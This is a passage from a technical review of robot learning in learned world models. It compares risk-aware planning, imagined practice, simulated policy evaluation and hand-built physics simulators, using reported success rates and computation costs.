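The planner also makes two other mistakes. It scores a plan by how close the agent ends up to the goal, so an agent stuck in the ice five chunks away looks better than one that has 15 chunks of the detour left. And it commits to one sequence of actions, which makes looking before acting seem like a waste of time. Suppose that two doors each lead to the goal in 10 chunks, but one of them is locked at random. Trying the wrong door costs 8 extra chunks, so guessing takes

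0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14

chunks on average. Visiting a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 chunks, for a total of 12. A fixed sequence of actions cannot depend on what the switch shows, so to this planner the visit is just a delay.

### Three repairs

The researchers' planner, CoLaP, keeps the learned model unchanged and adds a remedy for each of these failures.

To show the fall, a small network adds random variation to the model's prediction and so produces eight possible futures for each plan. It learns by minimising the energy score:

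E‖*z̃* − *z*‖ − ½ E‖*z̃* − *z̃′*‖

where *z* is what really happened, and *z̃* and *z̃′* are two separate samples. The left-hand term rewards samples that are close to the truth, and the other rewards samples that differ from each other. On the ice, always predicting 0.5 scores 0.5. Predicting 0 half the time and 1 half the time scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is better, so the network learns to keep the two outcomes apart.

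CoLaP also replaces distance with a learned estimate, *d*, of the time needed to get from one state to another, which can be longer in one direction than in the other. If *d* were the same both ways, falling would hardly matter. The fall takes one chunk, so climbing back out would take one as well, and

*d*(fallen, goal) ≤ *d*(fallen, ice) + *d*(ice, goal) ≤ 1 + *d*(ice, goal)

The planner would therefore treat the fall as a delay of at most one chunk. Training instead pushes *d* up between random pairs of states, while keeping it at or below 1 between states that followed each other in the recordings. No recording leads out of the ice, so nothing keeps the time from there to the goal small. This lets CoLaP learn which outcomes are permanent without labels.

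For the locked door, the planner splits the eight futures into two groups according to what the agent would observe after one or two chunks. It can then keep the original plan or choose an alternative for each group. This makes visiting the switch worthwhile, but it cannot help on the ice, where the agent gets no warning before it falls.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks, with 200 episodes each. Their comparison included the model's original planner and eight other methods, some of which used parts of CoLaP. These are six of the tasks and the overall average:

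| Task | Original planner | Best other method | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding ice | 75.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Choosing between a cracked floor and a safe door | 39.0% | 79.0% | 83.5% |
| Finding the unlocked door | 0.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% |
| Keeping an arm off a patch that breaks it | 57.0% | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Pushing a block past a pit | 37.5% | 42.0% | 13.5% |
| Carrying a cube past a hole | 0.0% | 32.5% | 0.5% |
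| Average of all nine tasks | 45.4% | 60.0% | 66.8% |

CoLaP came first or tied for first on all six tasks that involved moving through rooms or reaching with an arm. It did poorly on the tasks with objects, which are closest to what most robot arms do. On the cube task, a planner that used a single prediction never succeeded, even without the hole, because the model's internal state barely changed when the cube moved, a problem that better scoring of risk cannot fix.

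Giving a single-prediction planner about 20 times as many plans to search raised its average success rate on four tasks from 59.6% to 61.8%, still below CoLaP's 81.4%.

Extra caution made the agent safer on one task but less successful on another. In a separate test with a perfect simulator, the researchers scored plans by the agent's distance from the goal. When they averaged the scores over all the simulated futures, the agent fell through the ice in 17% of episodes. When they counted only the worst quarter of those futures, it fell in 4%, but its success at finding the unlocked door dropped from 87.5% to 55%. Scoring plans by expected time worked well on both tasks because it counts the full harm of a permanent failure as well as the time lost to avoiding risks.

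### Few examples of danger

CoLaP could learn about falls because its training data contained many of them. In one of the arm tasks, the arm broke in 21.6% of the 15,000 recorded episodes. That is more than 3,000 broken arms, which cost nothing in simulation. But moments when an accident could happen next were still rare, so the researchers repeated them until they made up half of the sampler's training sequences. They found these moments using the simulator's record of positions. A physical robot would have no such record to use unless somebody had already marked where the danger was.

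A careful operator's recordings contain few accidents. Suppose 100,000 recorded steps include ten in which something breaks. A model that misses all ten can still predict 99.99% of the steps correctly, and a test on similar recordings would barely reveal the problem. But the error bound depends on the worst error, not the average. If an action is certain to break the cup and the model assigns that outcome zero probability, *ε* is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

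A learned model is often least reliable in the dangerous situations where a robot most needs accurate predictions. Optimisation makes this worse by steering the policy towards outcomes whose value the model overestimates. People can supply the missing examples of failure if they already know which dangers to include. Li, Lei and colleagues staged failures with a real arm, and Zhao and colleagues simulated them.

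## Practice in a learned model compared with practice on real robots

These weaknesses would matter less if robots that practised in a learned model still did well in the real world, and several research groups have tested this on physical robots. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) also argues that agents should return to the real world only occasionally, to collect data and check the results.

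A fair test would have one copy of a policy practise on the robot and another copy practise in the model, and would spend the same amount on each. Most experiments don't meet this standard because the comparison policy gets little or no further practice.

### Three seconds of imagined movement

In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to sort coloured bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack clothes into a backpack and zip it up, and close a box with a cup inside. Their world model consists of a video predictor, which generates the images the robot's three cameras would show after a sequence of actions, and a value model, which estimates from those images how well the task is going.

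The video predictor starts from an existing video generator, Genie Envisioner, which generates 25 frames for all three cameras in less than two seconds, while Cosmos takes more than ten minutes. Genie Envisioner originally followed written prompts, so Yang and colleagues retrained it on public robot recordings that include the actions. They filled each training batch with recordings of only a few tasks, so that it contained many different actions in similar scenes and the predictor had to learn what difference the action made. Success on the brick task fell from 70% to 40% without this batching, and to 15% without the public recordings.

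The value model, *V*, learns in two ways. From demonstrations, it learns to estimate how much of the task is complete, by minimising

(*V*(*o*_t) − *t*/*T*)²

where *o*_t is the camera images at step *t* of a recording that lasts *T* steps. This gives a smooth signal, but one that barely reacts when a grasp slips. The value model therefore also learns from successful and failed attempts, with a reward of +1 at the end of a success and −1 at the end of a failure. As with HIL-SERL's critic, these rewards gradually affect the values of the earlier steps. In one imagined attempt, the value rises as the arm picks up a blue brick, then drops as the arm heads for the yellow bin.

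To practise, the policy starts from a recorded state and proposes a sequence of *H* actions. The predictor generates the resulting images, *ô*, and the system calculates the advantage

*A* = (1/*H*) Σ_{k=1..H} *V*(*ô*_{t+k}) − *V*(*o*_t)

If the value is 0.40 at the start and averages 0.46 over the imagined frames, the advantage is 0.06. The policy then learns to produce those actions with the advantage as an extra input, as in RECAP, except that the advantage label has ten levels instead of two.

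Each prediction covers about 1.7 seconds. The policy may continue from the imagined result only once, because errors build up, so its imagined practice runs for at most about 3.3 seconds at a time. This is enough because the value model scores every frame, so an attempt can be useful without reaching the end of the task.

Yang and colleagues tested every method in 20 real attempts per task:

| Method | Bricks | Backpack | Box |
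|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Imitation with human corrections | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| PPO, practising on the robot | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| DSRL, practising on the robot | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| RECAP | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

Over the three tasks, RISE succeeded in 53 of 60 trials and RECAP in 30, a gap far too large to be chance. But this version of RECAP learned only from the stored recordings that RISE also used, with no further practice on the robot. It also started from a different policy, because the original RECAP's was not available. Training it for another 50,000 steps on the same recordings didn't help, so imagined practice evidently improved RISE in a way that the recordings alone could not.

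The comparison with real practice is weaker. DSRL, which leaves the policy unchanged and learns to adjust the random noise that the policy turns into actions, had only 80 attempts on the robot. HIL-SERL's results suggest that real practice can do much better than either version tested here. RISE also drew on large public datasets through its video predictor.

### How much real data the policy still needs

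RISE started with 2,286 to 3,063 demonstrations for each task, plus 507 to 610 attempts by an earlier policy. For the box task, it also had 540 human corrections.

The policy also kept training on these recordings during its imagined practice. On the brick task, Yang and colleagues varied their share of the training data:

| Share of real recordings | Bricks picked and placed | Whole task completed |
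|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5% |
| 30% | 79% | 25% |
| 60% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% |

When only a tenth of the data was real, the robot could no longer even pick up a brick. Yang and colleagues think the policy forgot what it had learned from the recordings because there was so much imagined data. The 60% and 90% shares differ by only four successes in 20, so the best share is uncertain. The full method also scored higher in the main comparison than in this test, so this test's figures are comparable only with each other.

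Another test on the brick task measured how much imagined data helped. The policy succeeded in 35% of attempts without imagined data, 40% when it could try new actions only from recorded states, and 70% when it could also continue from imagined states. Most of the benefit seems to come from practising in situations that the recordings don't contain, where the predictor is also most likely to be wrong.

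### Practising with a sense of touch

In *Physical Canvas*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts touch as well as sight. Cameras inside the robot's fingertips record how the fingertips' soft surfaces deform, and the model generates these images alongside the ordinary camera views. This could help where sight is ambiguous. For example, a gripper holding a transparent test tube looks much the same when the tube is slipping.

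The model learns from 3,805 real attempts, many of them failures, at four tasks: placing a test tube in a rack, unscrewing a bottle cap, separating two toy blocks and turning one face of a Rubik's Cube. Three other networks then check its output during training, one for objects that appear or vanish, one for touch images that don't match the camera views, and one for outcomes that differ from the real recording.

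A policy then practises in the model, which stays fixed. Unlike in RISE, each imagined attempt continues until the end, and the network that recognises success supplies the reward. Xing and colleagues ran the resulting policies on the real robot three times:

| Task | π0.5 before | π0.5 after | Small policy before | Small policy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test tube | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
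| Bottle cap | 88.3% | 86.6% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Blocks | 46.6% | 63.3% | 25.0% | 41.6% |
| Rubik's Cube | 51.6% | 73.3% | 0% | 0% |

π0.5 is the large pretrained policy that RISE also used. Its average rose from 59.1% to 70.8%, but imagined practice did nothing for the small policy on the two tasks where it had never succeeded. A likely reason is that the policy learns as in WoVR, by comparing attempts within a group, which teaches it nothing if they all fail. Real practice with the same method would have the same problem.

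No policy in this experiment learned from further practice on the robot. The 3,805 attempts come to about 950 per task, almost exactly as many as RECAP used in one round of box assembly. A method like RECAP could have trained the policy on those attempts without a world model. Xing and colleagues did not try this, so their results don't show whether the attempts were more useful for training the world model than they would have been for training the policy.

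### Real practice, imagined practice and both

The WorldSample experiments come closer to a direct comparison, because Xue and colleagues ran every method on the same arm with the same 20 demonstrations per task. HIL-SERL practised on the robot, while WMPO practised only in the world model. VLAW imitated the 20 demonstrations and 50 successful attempts that the world model had generated. WorldSample practised on the robot and used the world model to produce extra data.

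| Method | Average success | Average training time |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 56% | 83 min |
| VLAW | 64% | not given |
| WMPO | 69% | 547 min |
| WorldSample | 82% | 64 min |

On all five tasks, practising only in the model gave better results than practising only on the robot, although it took more than six times as long. Adding model-generated data to real practice worked better still. The contrast was clearest on the hardest task, moving a ring from one peg to another. HIL-SERL, which practised only on the robot, succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 23% for WMPO, which practised only in the model, and 42% for WorldSample, which combined the two.

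There are several reasons for caution about these results. Xue and colleagues don't state how many trials each percentage is based on, and HIL-SERL did much worse than its developers reported. They tested adapted versions of WMPO and VLAW built on HIL-SERL's small policy, so the scores may not reflect the original methods. All the methods that used a world model shared the same one, which had learned from the robot's own practice, so WMPO still needed real practice to train its model, though not its policy.

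WorldSample generates extra data by altering recorded sequences of robot actions. It scales each type of movement by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, adds a little noise and uses the video model to predict the outcome. A separate network labels each outcome a success or a failure. The policy trains on a balanced mixture of successes and failures, because too many imagined successes would make its critic overestimate the value of actions. WorldSample introduces imagined data gradually as the policy's uncertainty about its actions falls, and limits them to 30% of a batch.

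These limits made a difference on a task where the robot inserts a block into a hole. The full method reached 95% in 30 minutes. Without the gradual introduction, it reached 61%, slightly below the 63% that HIL-SERL achieved with no imagined data. Without the balancing, it reached 76%. With neither safeguard, it reached 86% after 69 minutes. Oddly, removing both did less harm than removing either one alone, and the results may vary a good deal from run to run.

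WorldSample needed 59% fewer training steps than HIL-SERL, an average of 23,000 instead of 56,000. But training time fell by only 23%.

Xue and colleagues also measured how closely the model's video matched real recordings of the robot, using a score in decibels (PSNR). Before training on any data from this robot, the model scored 8.5. Training on demonstrations raised the score only to 10.3, but training on the robot's own attempts raised it to 28.4, which cut the original squared error to about a hundredth. The test clips also came from the robot's own attempts, so they favoured the model trained on similar ones. Still, a policy practises in these situations, and demonstrations did little to prepare the model for them.

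### Going back to a decision

A world model also lets a policy return to an earlier moment and try a different action, which is impossible on a real robot. Once a curling stone has left the gripper, for example, nobody can put the world back exactly as it was. In *Rollback*, Luo and colleagues save the model's internal state at each decision so that the policy can return to it.

The search starts from a real attempt, whether it succeeded or failed. At selected points along it, the policy proposes alternative actions, and the model plays each one forward to see whether the attempt succeeds. The system revisits promising branches more often, and also returns to points where the alternatives led to different outcomes. The value of an action, *q*, is the share of the continuations after it that succeed, and the system compares it with the best alternative from the same point:

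*ρ* = *q* / *q*_max

Suppose a gentle push succeeds in three of four continuations and a hard push in one of four. The gentle push gets a *ρ* of 1 and the hard push gets 1/3, which become a 5 and a 2 on the five-level scale that labels actions for training. Everything before the push was the same, so the difference in outcome is evidence about the push itself.

While the computers search, one physical robot keeps practising with the latest policy. Its attempts provide new starting points for the search and data for correcting the world model.

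Luo and colleagues tested this on removing blocks from a Jenga tower, tossing a ball into a bucket, and tabletop curling against a person. They also built their own version of RISE, which used the same world model as Rollback:

| Method | Jenga (150 trials) | Ball tossing (90 trials) | Curling (135 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 48.7% | 23.3% | 48.9% |
| RECAP | 56.0% | 25.6% | 51.1% |
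| RISE, rebuilt | 58.7% | 28.9% | 52.6% |
| Rollback | 69.3% | 40.0% | 64.4% |

This comparison is the most reliable because it ran 375 trials per method. Rollback succeeded 227 times and the rebuilt RISE 185 times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But RISE barely beat RECAP, which succeeded 176 times. RISE's very large lead in Yang and colleagues' tests did not carry over to another laboratory's tasks and model. A competitor's version of a method is often less well tuned than the original, and these tasks may also suit RISE less, but the result is a reason not to assume that imagined practice generally doubles success.

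The table makes Rollback's advantage over an equal amount of real practice look clearer than it is. Luo and colleagues state that RECAP also trained for about eight hours with one robot. However, Rollback's training began from a RECAP policy with the same success rates as the one in the table, 25.6% on ball tossing and 51.1% on curling. If they are the same policy, Rollback had its eight hours with the robot in addition to whatever time RECAP had.

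Continuing to correct the world model seems to have been essential for ball tossing. With a frozen model, the policy ended at 26.7%, one more success in 90 than at the start. Freezing the model made less difference on the Jenga task, where the success rate was 64.7% with a frozen model and 69.3% with continued correction. World-Gymnast, an earlier method that Luo and colleagues describe, also examined updating the model with real experience and used a vision-language model to judge the imagined attempts.

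The finished policies outperformed the people who had taught them. Rollback succeeded in 40% of ball tosses, compared with 16.5% for operators steering the robot and 31.5% for people throwing by hand. Each human figure is an average over only three people, but Rollback's lead over the operators is large. A policy that only imitated its teachers would be unlikely to outperform them by this much.

### Paying for computation instead

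These studies reduced the need for robot time in very different ways, and at very different costs:

| Study | Real data per task | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | about 3,000 to 3,700 recorded attempts | about 3,500 GPU-hours |
| Xing and colleagues | about 950 attempts for the model, plus demonstrations for the policy | about 4,600 accelerator-hours for all four tasks |
| Xue and colleagues | 20 demonstrations and about an hour of practice | not given |
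| Luo and colleagues | demonstrations and about eight hours of practice | 384 GPU-hours, plus preparing the model |

Most of the computation for RISE went into general training of the video predictor, which took 16 graphics processors about a week. Adapting the predictor to new tasks and training the value model took eight processors another four days. Together, the two stages used about 3,500 processor-hours, which would cost about $7,000 at $2 per hour. A laboratory teaching a robot many tasks could spread the cost of the general training over all of them.

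Rollback used 48 processors per robot, which would cost $96 an hour at the same price. For that money, a laboratory could probably pay someone to supervise several more robots, if the robots are cheap and the tasks are easy to reset. None of the four studies tested this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the bottleneck from physical interaction to computation. This is worthwhile if the price of computation keeps falling faster than the prices of robots and labour, or if real attempts are likely to break something.

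### Ranking policies before trying them

A learned model could save real trials even if it were used only for testing. In the Mulligan experiments, testing took more robot time than the recorded practice. A model used for testing can also be less accurate than one used for training, because a fixed policy can't adapt to exploit the model's errors.

Xing and colleagues ran three kinds of policy in their model and on the real robot, with three batches of 20 starting scenes for each policy and task. Averaged over the four tasks, the correlation between success rates in the model and on the robot was 0.60 before they trained the model to reproduce real outcomes, and 0.89 afterwards. The model's video did not become consistently sharper, so a model can get better at evaluating policies without producing better-looking video.

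The version of the model with all three checks was better for testing, but only slightly better for training. π0.5 reached a success rate of 70.8% on real robots after training in that version, compared with 67.5% after training in a version with none of the checks.

A high correlation is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Each was calculated from nine points, but these came from only three policies, which differed greatly. On the test tube task, the small policy never succeeded while π0.5 succeeded half the time, so a fairly crude model could rank them correctly. Developers more often have to choose between two versions of the same policy that perform almost equally well. Correlation also ignores constant error. A model that overestimated every success rate by 20 percentage points would have a perfect correlation but would still mislead anyone deciding whether a policy was ready for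 use.

Several companies now offer or use simulated testing. 1X, a humanoid robot maker, reports that its world model's evaluations correlate highly with real ones, and it uses the model to choose between versions of a policy. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation* describes a video model that needs only starting images and can generate up to 30 seconds of robot activity in real time. In its examples, the model correctly shows one policy putting a red cube in a bowl and another failing to move a water bottle.

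In *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), World Labs instead reconstructs a real task as an interactive simulation. To test this approach, the company ran each version of a cube-handling policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on a robot. It reports that the versions ranked in the same order in both settings and failed in similar places, though the text gives no correlation.

Running 2,000 trials removes nearly all the luck from a test, but it can't remove the simulator's own errors. Suppose that two policies really succeed 60% and 70% of the time, and that the simulator misjudges each of them by a random amount. The chance of picking the better policy is then roughly as follows:

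| Test of each policy | Chance of picking the better one |
|---|---|
| 20 real trials | 75% |
| 100 real trials | 93% |
| 2,000 simulated trials, typical error of 5 points | 92% |
| 2,000 simulated trials, typical error of 10 points | 76% |

With a typical error of 5 percentage points, the simulator provides as much information as nearly 100 real trials. With an error of 10 points, it provides as much as about 20, and running it for longer would not help. A developer can measure the error only by also testing some policies on a real robot. But if the error is small, the developer could use the simulator to reject most of the weak policies and test only the remaining few on the robot.

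### Simulators with physics written by hand

Some roboticists agree that robots should practise outside the real world but doubt that they should do it in a learned video model. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to follow the path of large language models, which first learned by imitating text and then improved through reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments. He thinks people can't realistically keep correcting a robot by hand on every new task. He has "a high degree of confidence" in training robots in traditional simulators that engineers match to real scenes.

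The strongest evidence for this view comes from walking. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the robotics company Figure collected years' worth of simulated experience in a few hours, and that its robot then walked in the real world without any adjustment. The ANYmal D results in *Robotic World Model* also support it, because training with PPO in a physics simulator took less time than training with the learned model. Learning the physics from data adds little when engineers already know it well.

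Lee adds that the approach doesn't work as well for many other tasks. A walking robot mostly deals with the ground and its own body, which its manufacturer can describe precisely, but a robot arm has to handle whatever people put in front of it. Engineers may not know a bag's weight or friction, for example, or how it folds.

World Labs claims to have overcome much of this. Its engineers record the robot, its surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations, and use them to build a simulation. They then play the same actions in the simulation and on the robot to check that the objects move the same way. Policies trained only in these simulations then plugged in cables, routed a power cord around a refrigerator, transferred test tubes, and picked single markers and pencils out of a pile. The company reports that each of these five systems ran for an hour without human intervention.

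If each attempt took 30 seconds, the robot would make 120 in an hour, and completing them all without help would suggest that fewer than about one attempt in 40 needs a person. That would be impressive for cable handling. But World Labs doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rates, and it sells the technology and could have chosen which hour to show. The policies used "zero real-world training data" in the sense that they did not train on recordings from the robot, but the simulator required real recordings and demonstrations.

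A physics simulator has some clear advantages for practice. It tracks every object, so nothing disappears or moves without a cause. In the curling experiments, by contrast, Luo and colleagues' frozen video model moved a stone that had already stopped, which would have changed the score. A physics simulator also records contacts and forces exactly, so the reward need not depend on a network that judges success from generated images.

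Luo and colleagues reply that such a simulator is hard to correct. Engineers can adjust settings such as friction or mass, but they can't easily make it reproduce an effect missing from its equations. A learned model can train directly on new recordings. Doing so reduced the average error in its predicted video by a third on 64 real curling attempts, with the largest improvement towards the end of each attempt. However, the corrected model had trained on those same attempts, so the test doesn't show how well it would predict new ones.

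Small mismatches with the real world still matter in both simulators and learned models. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, describes a "last centimeter gap", in which a slight error in position or contact makes a grasp fail or causes a collision. A policy trained in simulation lifted an object in only 36.7% of attempts when the real table was six millimetres higher than expected. Fitting the robot with a gripper that gives way slightly on contact, without changing the policy or the simulator, raised this to 63.3% and reduced the share of attempts that triggered a safety stop from 53.3% to 16.7%. A softer gripper should also help a policy trained in a learned model, and may cost much less than making either kind of model accurate to the millimetre.

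The choice between learned and engineered simulators is also becoming less sharp. World Labs uses a generative model to create the scenes for robot simulation, so part of its simulator is learned. *Terrain-Grounded Imagination* did the reverse, learning a model of the robot's movement and taking the shape of the ground from a map. Both build in what engineers already know and learn the rest from data.
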